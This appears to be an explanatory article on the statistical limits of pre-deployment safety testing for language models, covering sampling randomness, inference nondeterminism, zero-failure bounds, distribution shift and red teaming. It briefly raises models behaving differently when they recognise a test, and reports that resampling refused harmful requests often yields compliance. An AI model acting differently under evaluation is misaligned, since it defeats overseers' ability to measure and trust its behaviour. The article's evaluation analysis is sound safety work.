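# Can pre-deployment testing guarantee safe outputs from stochastic language models in production?

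## How language models produce varying outputs and what a guarantee would mean

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. Before release, developers usually test the model by sending it a set of prompts and counting how many outputs break a requirement, such as "the reply is valid JSON" or "the reply contains no medical dosing advice". After release, the model handles live traffic, the requests sent by real users and programs. Whether a clean test, one with no observed failures, can guarantee safe outputs on live traffic depends on where the variation in the outputs comes from and on what "guarantee" means. People use the word in at least three different ways.

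### Sampling and temperature

Engineers call the pieces of text tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Software called the decoder then picks one token at random with those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again.

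*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy example of a customer-support agent choosing among four next steps. The example treats each step as a single token and gives the tokens scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
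| Ask a question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Suppose denying the request is the unwanted continuation. At temperature 0.5 it occurs about once in a thousand runs, so a tester who repeats the prompt a hundred times has roughly a 90% chance of never seeing it. At temperature 2 it occurs about once in thirteen runs, even though the scores are the same. A test at one temperature therefore gives the wrong failure rate for a product that runs at another.

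Lowering the temperature shrinks the unwanted probability but never brings it to zero, because an exponential is always positive. Some decoding methods, such as top-p sampling, do remove unlikely tokens. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.99, it would remove the denial at temperature 0.5 but keep it at temperature 2. Because top-p selects tokens by rank, it also keeps a harmful token that ranks high.

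Random differences compound over a long output because each chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to score the next one. In an agent, a model that calls tools and acts on the results, a single changed token can lead to a different database query or refund. Nobody can list all the possible outputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just twenty tokens.

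A good test score may not show how much a model's outputs vary. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) examined a very small model that plans manufacturing steps and scores 100% on its test set. They unrolled its token choices into a tree of possible outputs with their probabilities. One version with the perfect score still put over 9% of its probability on plans that never appear when the decoder always takes the most likely token. Not all of those plans are wrong, since a factory can usually make a part in several ways, but the accuracy score doesn't show that the model can produce them.

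### Temperature zero on a shared server

The obvious way to remove this variation is to set the temperature to zero. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at zero. Serving software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. This involves no random draw, so the same prompt should give the same text.

Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a model's outputs identical on ordinary servers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace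 as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The cause is that computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server groups requests from many users into batches to use its processors efficiently, and the size of the batch changes how low-level routines, called kernels, split up long sums. The token scores for one user's prompt therefore shift in their last digits with the load on the server. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the outputs diverge from that token on.

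Thinking Machines Lab showed that, contrary to a popular explanation, variation in generated text mostly does not come from parallel processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave identical bits every time. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also distinguishes run-to-run variation from variation caused by the surrounding batch, and documents kernel code in which the batch size determines how many pieces an attention sum is split into. In testing, prompts run one by one on a quiet machine may therefore repeat perfectly but vary once the server is busy.

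Factors other than batching can also make outputs diverge. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines divergence when every request runs alone, but the server may or may not reuse stored computation for the beginning of a prompt. *Vosti* (2026) adds two more factors, splitting long prompts into chunks and computing several candidate tokens at once, and concludes that determinism has to hold across the kernels and the scheduling software together.

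Using kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size made all 1,000 of the Feynman completions identical. The two main open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, have since added such a mode as an option. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that one group of prompts produced up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials in SGLang's normal mode, while every group produced exactly one in deterministic mode. The mode also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so that sampling above temperature zero is repeatable too. Deterministic mode was 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still labels the equivalent feature a beta.

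*LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic processing can cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, and suggested that this may be why operators rarely use deterministic mode for live traffic. Designs with less overhead keep appearing, such as *CoRun* (2026), which uses scheduling and padding instead of special kernels.

Customers of hosted models get only limited assurance that they can reproduce an output. OpenAI describes its seed parameter as a best effort and states that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Microsoft warns that some variation is still "not uncommon" even when the seed and the server's reported configuration both match, and Cohere notes that updates to a model may invalidate a seed. Some models no longer let customers set the temperature to zero. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, dropped support for the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that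 passes requests on to many companies' models.

### Why a deterministic model would still surprise its testers

One prompt can yield many outputs, and live traffic contains prompts that nobody tested. These are separate problems, and the last few paragraphs concern only the first.

If a vendor solves that problem completely, with invariant kernels, greedy decoding and frozen weights, the model gives exactly one output for each prompt. Testing 10,000 prompts then establishes the outputs for those prompts but not for any others. Testing can guarantee safe outputs only when there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. The manufacturing model that Spieker and colleagues examined accepts only 7,840 part descriptions, so an afternoon of computing might be enough to test them all. A chat assistant has more possible twenty-token prompts than anyone could ever test, and most prompts are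 longer.

A model's prompt can also change when the user repeats the same question, because the prompt often includes retrieved documents, stored memory, database rows and the results of earlier tool calls. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed cannot keep a webpage or a database row unchanged.

A little algebra separates the two problems. Call the probability that one fixed prompt x produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, e(x), and let q(x) be the share of live traffic that prompt x makes up. The failure rate on live traffic is then

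p = Σₓ q(x) · e(x)

Deterministic decoding makes every e(x) either 0 or 1. It leaves q(x) unchanged and can raise or lower the total failure rate. Suppose a single token decides between an acceptable and an unacceptable reply. On 99% of requests the unacceptable token has probability 0.001, and on the remaining 1% it has probability 0.6. Sampling gives a failure rate of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 0.7%. Greedy decoding never fails on the large group and always fails on the small one, so its failure rate is 1%. If the 0.6 were 0.4, greedy decoding would remove every failure. Whether it raises or lowers a real product's failure rate depends on prompts that the testers may never have tried.

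### Three senses of "guarantee"

**An absolute guarantee** means that no output ever breaks the requirement, whatever the request or random draw. Testing can refute the guarantee by finding one counterexample, but it can establish the guarantee only in the rare case of a deterministic model with few possible inputs. Training can't establish it for a model that samples from the full softmax, because every sequence of tokens keeps some positive probability. Something outside the model has to rule out the failing outputs, such as a decoder that gives forbidden tokens zero probability (constrained decoding) or a check on each output before anyone uses it.

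**A statistical bound** is a claim that the failure rate is below some figure, with a stated confidence, on a stated distribution of requests. An example is "with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests like those of last March lead to a failure." The 95% describes the method, which produces a false bound at most one time in twenty. The bound applies only to requests like those of last March. Statistical theory determines how low a bound can be supported by a test of a given size that finds no failures.

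Spieker and colleagues obtain bounds without sampling, by adding up the probabilities of the outputs in their tree. For each input they analyse, the resulting interval holds with certainty rather than at a confidence level. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities. Any violation it finds is real, but they acknowledge that it can miss violations in the branches it cuts off.

A **forecast** is an estimate of the failure rate, such as 3 in 100,000 requests next month. It doesn't guarantee that the rate will stay below that value. One judges a forecast by how well earlier forecasts matched the failure rates later observed in live traffic.

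The distance between an absolute guarantee and even a very good bound becomes visible at scale. If each request fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p. If the requests are independent draws from the same distribution, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a failure rate of one in a million and receives ten million requests, the chance that every request passes is 0.999999 raised to the power of ten million, or about 0.000045. At least one failure is therefore 99.995% likely, and the expected number is ten. A test of 1,000 requests from the same distribution would have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

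| Failure rate p | At least one failure in 1,000 test requests | At least one failure in 10 million live requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 99.995% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 1% |

A vendor who wants to be 99% sure of no failures in ten million requests needs a failure rate of about one in a billion. The formula also applies to deterministic models, because p averages over prompts. Its weak assumption is that requests fail independently. Users retry the same prompt, and a faulty update affects everyone at once, so real failures tend to cluster. Clustering lowers the chance of seeing at least one failure but increases the number of failures on bad days, while the expected number stays at n × p.

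### Requirements for code and requirements for judgement

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether a given output failed. For some requirements, a short program can check this. It can verify that a reply is valid JSON, that an agent called only permitted tools, or that a refund stays below a spending limit. Such a program tests the requirement itself, so two correct programs always agree.

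Other requirements, such as that a reply not be harmful or misleading, need judgement. No program contains their definition, so a person or another model has to judge the reply, and either can be wrong. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) had two language models label whether other models had refused, partly answered or fully answered harmful requests. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Larsen also traced at least 9 of 81 apparent changes in one model's behaviour at temperature zero to noise in the judge alone.

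Commercial products combine enforced rules with estimates. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a strict mode for tool calls that yields JSON matching a schema, and safety classifiers for biology and cybersecurity that decline requests. Strict mode can enforce its rule because code can decide whether JSON matches a schema. The classifiers estimate something code can't decide, so they have a miss rate (failing outputs let through) and a false-block rate (acceptable outputs stopped).

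Many real requirements include both something a program can check and something that takes judgment. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries, one that selects active customers and one that selects active and pending customers. A program can confirm that both are valid, but which one is right depends on what the user wanted. An absolute guarantee therefore makes sense for a query's validity but hardly for its rightness. Even a statistical bound on rightness holds only relative to a named judge, because it limits how often that judge would object.

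## What statistical theory says a finite test can establish

A clean test supports a statistical bound because a model with a high failure rate would probably have failed at least once. As before, n independent requests that each fail with probability p all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open:

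(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

p ≈ 3 / n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds for small p. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees no failures can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

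Skipping the approximation gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero failures. The general Clopper-Pearson method also covers tests that did find failures. For x failures in n tests, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k requests out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing x failures or fewer. One failure in 10,000 tests gives a bound of 0.047%, compared with 0.030% for none.

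Published bounds differ slightly because some authors split the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, which turns 3/n into about 3.7/n. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use this two-sided version in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They sample one fixed prompt many times, so their interval bounds the elicitation probability for that prompt only.

### From 10,000 clean tests to a day of traffic

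Suppose a vendor runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. The failure rate could still be as high as 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the product handles ten million requests a day from the same distribution, it could fail up to 3,000 times a day.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, at 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
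| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The 3,000 is a ceiling. The true number may be far lower, or zero, and the clean test can't distinguish between these cases.

A vendor needs about 3N tests without a failure to bound the expected number of failures in N live requests at one. This is impractical for a popular chatbot but feasible for an internal tool that handles 100 requests a day, which would need about 110,000 such tests to cover a year of use.

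The bound also holds only if nobody tuned the model to the test. If a vendor finds a failure, rewrites the instructions to the model and reruns the same 10,000 requests without a failure, the rule of three no longer applies. The vendor chose the new instructions because they pass those requests. To get a valid bound, the vendor would have to test the new instructions on a newly drawn sample of requests.

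### How much evidence a clean benchmark provides

The same equation gives the chance that an unsafe model passes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 such requests has a 59.4% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of producing none in all 520. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, which is part of a security company. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and a calculator is enough to check the main figures.

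The 59.4% doesn't show how far a clean result should change anyone's mind, since a safer model might pass only slightly more often. Kaur therefore compares two hypotheses, that the model's failure rate is p and that it is half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean test under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio of 0.1 means the result multiplies the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis by ten. For 520 clean prompts and a p of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the worse one a probability of 44%. If p is 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07 and that probability drops to about 7%.

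| Failure rate p | Chance of passing 520 tests | Clean tests needed to hold the chance of passing below 5% | Clean tests needed to shift the odds tenfold | Clean tests needed to shift the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

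A few hundred tests without a failure are therefore strong evidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Kaur wrote the paper partly to dispute the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and the arithmetic supports Kaur on this point. Seven of the eight public test suites in the paper have more than the 299 prompts that the 5% standard requires at this rate. The result is just as useful for ordinary quality control. If a change to a product's instructions breaks the format of one reply in fifty, 150 tests have a 95% chance of revealing it and cost very little to run.

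Strong evidence against a 1% failure rate does not rule out many failures. The safer of Kaur's two hypotheses is then a rate of 0.5%, which means 50,000 failures at ten million requests a day. That may be tolerable for badly formatted replies but not for errors in medical dosing advice.

The required shift in the odds depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and Kaur derives the threshold from this comparison. Someone who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay would need a hundredfold shift, shown in the last column of the table.

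Comparing the failure rates of two models takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate. A report that a new version is "twice as safe" may therefore rest on a test that had little chance of detecting such an improvement, even if the test supports a useful upper bound on the failure rate.

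Kaur also claims that, at a 1% failure rate, a clean run on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This is correct but less striking than it sounds, because both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate two or three times, so even a single failure favours the lower rate. A clean run outweighs a single failure that favours the higher rate only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, a single failure carries more evidence than a clean run, about 26 times as much at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

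No affordable test is large enough to assess failure rates below some level. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the largest feasible test and finds that it cannot produce even a twofold shift in the odds for rates under about 1.4 in 100,000. That test size is an assumption about budgets. A vendor that can run and grade ten million prompts lowers this threshold a hundredfold, provided the grading is good enough.

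Grading errors can easily weaken this bound. If a judge recognises only a share s of the failing outputs, a clean result bounds s × p instead of p, and the bound on p rises to 3/(s × n). If the judge catches half of the failures, 10,000 clean tests are consistent with up to 6,000 failures a day instead of 3,000. This is a practical concern because the two judges in Larsen's experiment disagreed on about one label in nine.

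### When test prompts resemble each other

The rule of three applies to independent draws. Benchmarks often consist of variations on a few dozen templates, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the next one too. The extra variations therefore add less information than the same number of independent prompts would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

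DEFF = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

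Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide when there are no failures, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ from family to family. With the same numbers, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%. Under both methods, clustering weakens the evidence from a test with no failures, but the size of the effect differs considerably. In the extreme case, where all the prompts in a family pass or fail together, 520 prompts amount to about 21 tests and the bound is 13%.

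Sampling the same prompt repeatedly creates the tightest clusters. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in total, and reported that for four prompts the model had given a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that elicit such a response. Users' risk depends on the share of responses that are harmful, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 were. One of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples, so the responses to one prompt were clearly not independent of each other.

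A tester who wants to bound the live failure rate with a fixed budget should therefore spend each sample on a newly drawn request.

### The assumption that links the test to live traffic

All these bounds apply to the distribution the test prompts came from. Let t(x) be the share of prompt x in the test distribution and q(x) its share of live traffic. A clean test bounds Σ t(x) · e(x), the failure rate on the test distribution. The vendor wants to know Σ q(x) · e(x), the failure rate on live traffic, and without a further assumption the first sum places no limit on the second. Kaur proves this with a model that fails on requests that almost never occur in the test but make up nearly all of the live traffic, so it will pass the test and then fail almost every user.

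In a milder case, suppose a vendor tests a pharmacy assistant only in English, and the assistant omits a required warning whenever a customer writes in Portuguese. If a tenth of the customers write in Portuguese, the failure rate is 10%, and ten million more tests in English would not reveal it.

To apply a bound to live traffic, the vendor needs a linking assumption, which states how the test and live distributions are related. One such assumption is that no kind of request is more than c times as common in live traffic as in the test, so q(x) ≤ c · t(x) for every x. The live failure rate is then at most c times the rate on the test distribution. If c is 20, the bound of 0.03% from 10,000 clean tests becomes 0.6%.

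Another possible assumption is that a share s of live traffic is unlike anything in the test, while the rest matches the test distribution. In the worst case the model fails on all of the unfamiliar share, so the live failure rate is at most s plus the test bound. If s is 2% and the test bound is 0.03%, the live failure rate is at most about 2.03%, or 203,000 failures a day on ten million requests. More tests from the same source would reduce only the 0.03%.

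Test results are a much better guide to behaviour in production when the test requests are drawn at random from last month's logs. This assumes that next month's users will ask for similar things, and a new product has no logs. The model must also behave the same way in the test as in use, which may not be true if it recognises that it is being tested.

Kaur measured how far apart the two distributions are in practice by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of 400 harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. One method scored similarity by shared words and word pairs, the other by a neural network's numerical representation of each prompt's meaning. By both methods, the benchmark prompts scored more than three times as high for similarity to each other (0.18 and 0.19) as for similarity to the chat queries (0.057 and 0.055).

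This is weaker evidence than it looks, because prompts written to elicit harm should differ from everyday questions about recipes and homework. Kaur also calculated distances between whole collections of prompts, and the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real chats (0.014 to 0.020). The chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M are ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely benchmarks match real attackers' requests. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests. Similarity between prompts also doesn't show whether the model fails on unfamiliar ones. The measurements do establish that nobody can assume a vendor's benchmark score is evidence about ordinary traffic.

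### The older argument about very high reliability

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a typical requirement for flight-critical systems: a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. They treated the software as a black box that receives a stream of inputs and fails on each with the same small probability, which is also the model behind the rule of three.

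A system that just meets the requirement fails once every 10¹⁰ hours on average. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear in a test of one copy, or 114 years in a test of 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli then examined two ways engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests.

The first was the reliability growth model, in which engineers test a program, fix each bug that appears, record how the failure rate falls and extrapolate the curve. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs had been removed, but the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

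The second was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli show that measuring how often versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the whole system directly. Engineers could test for a hundred years, see no coincident failures and conclude that the versions were independent, even though the true rate was a thousand times higher than independence implies.

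As an exception, Butler and Finelli found that a system that receives few inputs in use but can process them quickly in testing may be testable even to very high standards. In their calculation, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. The internal tool with 100 requests a day benefits from the same effect. They caution that deciding whether each answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

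Also in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered combining testing with evidence from good engineering practice, the record of earlier products and step-by-step improvement. Together these sources support stronger claims than any one alone, but in their view those claims still fall well short of what the most demanding applications require. Even if engineers built a system that met those requirements, they wouldn't know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

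Few chatbots have to meet requirements as strict as those for an aircraft, which is a fair objection to applying the argument to language models. But a high volume of requests has much the same effect as a strict requirement. A product with ten million requests a day needs 30 million tests without a failure to bound its failures at one a day.

Some later papers cited the 1993 work as if it had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject that reading and call the idea of one limit for all systems absurd. They accept that cheaper computers have made much longer tests possible. Doubts about the test equipment and the method for deciding which outputs are correct then begin to matter more than the number of tests. This applies to a language model whose vendor can afford millions of test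 prompts but has only another model to judge the outputs.

Their advice in 1993 was to design the surrounding system so that nobody depends on the software being extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines that forbid engineers to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

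### Prior knowledge

Unlike the rule of three, a Bayesian analysis uses what the tester knew before the test. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that expresses someone's beliefs before the test, and updates it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini show that if the prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible, a period of testing without failures gives only a 50:50 chance that an equally long period of use will also be free of failures. For the vendor with 10,000 clean tests and ten million requests a day, that period of use is about 86 seconds. Littlewood and Strigini concede that nobody really believes such a prior.

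A more optimistic prior can make the upper bound much smaller. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on X-rays. Doctors had given it to 167 patients, and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and it would be odd to ignore that. With a prior that averages 0.15% and gives a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, the upper bound falls to 0.11%.

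This result depends mostly on the prior, which carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients. Working through the formula shows that the prior puts about two-thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million, before any patient has received the new agent. Winkler and colleagues also show that several priors that statisticians regard as neutral give very different bounds when a test finds no failures. They argue for stating one's real beliefs openly, which is sensible for making decisions but less useful for a vendor who has to convince a sceptical customer.

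Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. Engineers test it for 1,000 hours and see no failures. In one of the worked cases, they can conclude that the system meets the requirement only if they gave it a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test. The test raises that to 50%, so nearly all of their confidence comes from what they believed beforehand.

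For a language model, the most natural source of prior knowledge is the previous version's record in production. If that version failed once in 50,000 requests over a year, few people would expect its successor to fail once in 100. Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning when each change is small and engineers understand how the parts interact. They note that in large conventional programs a fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on many kinds of request at once, so the old version's record is weaker evidence about the new one than it would be for a machine with one redesigned part.

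Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as an estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her calculated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using their own estimate of that rate. The bound seemed the cautious choice, but it made the illness look less likely. A vendor makes a similar mistake if it uses its 0.03% bound on the failure rate to estimate how many of its monitoring system's alarms are genuine, because too high a failure rate makes the alarms look more trustworthy than they are.

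### Skilled red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, adapting each attempt to what they have learned. A skilled red team can find failures in an afternoon that a million random prompts would miss, so red teaming might seem exempt from the statistical limits on finite testing.

Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to red-team campaigns. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A campaign that finds nothing has the likelihood ratio (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, that result multiplies the odds in favour of safety by nine. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 random prompts to shift the odds as much. Three campaigns that find nothing shift the odds more than a hundredfold.

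The gain depends on the difference between the two probabilities. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by only 1.5. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a red team's failure is informative. These numbers are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real team. To measure q₁, the rate for unsafe models, a laboratory would have to let the team attack a model it knows is unsafe, and Kaur reports that laboratories almost never publish that rate.

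A hundred adaptive probes by one expert count as a single trial, because each depends on the ones before. A second trial requires another team to start from the beginning without knowing what the first one tried.

Red teaming avoids the large samples that random testing needs, but it measures how hard a model is to attack rather than how often it fails. If a red team cannot produce a particular kind of output, that is evidence that a determined attacker would also have difficulty. To turn this into a failure rate on live traffic, the vendor would need to know how many users attack the model and how skilled they are. Red teaming also reveals little about accidental failures that nobody thought to look for, such as a wrong dose in one of a million routine replies. Statistical methods that steer a model towards harmful text can estimate the rates of rarer failures than plain sampling finds.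 *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes such a method for harmful outputs that may appear only after 10,000 or more samples of one query. Someone still has to choose the queries and define what counts as harm.

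## Laboratory experiments on repeated sampling and rare failures

A tester who uses every sample on a different prompt gets the best estimate of the overall failure rate but learns almost nothing about any single prompt, because one safe reply could come from a prompt that never fails or from one that fails a third of the time. Some researchers have therefore sent the same prompts repeatedly. Others have studied failures so rare that even thousands of repeats would miss them.

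### Twenty runs of the same prompt

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model replied to each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once across the 20 replies for 18% of requests with Gemma and for 26% to 28% with the other three models.

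Mixing temperatures accounts for part of this. At a fixed temperature of 1, five runs produced more than one label for 13% to 24% of the prompts. At temperature zero, the share was still 5% to 12%. One likely reason is rounding differences on the server, which can change the text between runs. Llama wrote exactly the same text all five times for 73% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. Another likely reason is that the judge labeled responses inconsistently.

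Many of the changes are also mild, such as a switch from refusing to partly answering. When Larsen merged partial answers with refusals, the average share of prompts with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The changes cluster in topics where the rule is vague. Of 112 prompts that asked for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 runs shared a label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was unstable.

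For Llama, Larsen also calculated how often a single run gives the same label as the majority of all 20 runs. The two agree 92.5% of the time, so a test with one run per prompt would mislabel about one prompt in thirteen. Agreement rises to 95.1% with three runs and 97.8% with ten. It also varies with temperature. A single run agrees with the majority of five runs at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

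A benchmark that runs each prompt once gives an unbiased estimate of the average probability that its prompts elicit a failure, but it is much less reliable at showing which prompts cause the failures. Suppose a model refuses a request in 15 runs and complies in 5. The majority label is "refusal", so a single run that shows compliance counts as mislabeled, even though a safety tester would most want to see that run. Across many prompts, such runs appear in the right proportion, so they don't bias the estimated failure rate.

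Stable labels don't make a model safe either. Of the four models, Gemma had the most stable labels but refused least often, in 78.5% of its replies. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, where the labels changed most. Larsen suspects that some replies at that temperature were too incoherent to be useful.

Unstable refusals matter most when a user can ask again. Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. Larsen estimated that half of those would need two or fewer attempts to produce it, and that 69% would need five or fewer. This group leaves out most of the rarer failures, because a prompt that elicits compliance once in 100 runs has an 82% chance of producing none in 20.

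All these results are for individual prompts from two sets of harmful requests, tested on models far smaller than the leading ones. Larsen leaves open whether larger models' responses vary as much.

### Three samples compared with a hundred

Repeating a prompt more times should reveal rarer failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows an idea from electronics, where engineers heat or shake components to make them fail sooner. The equivalent for a language model is to repeat the prompt many times and raise the sampling temperature.

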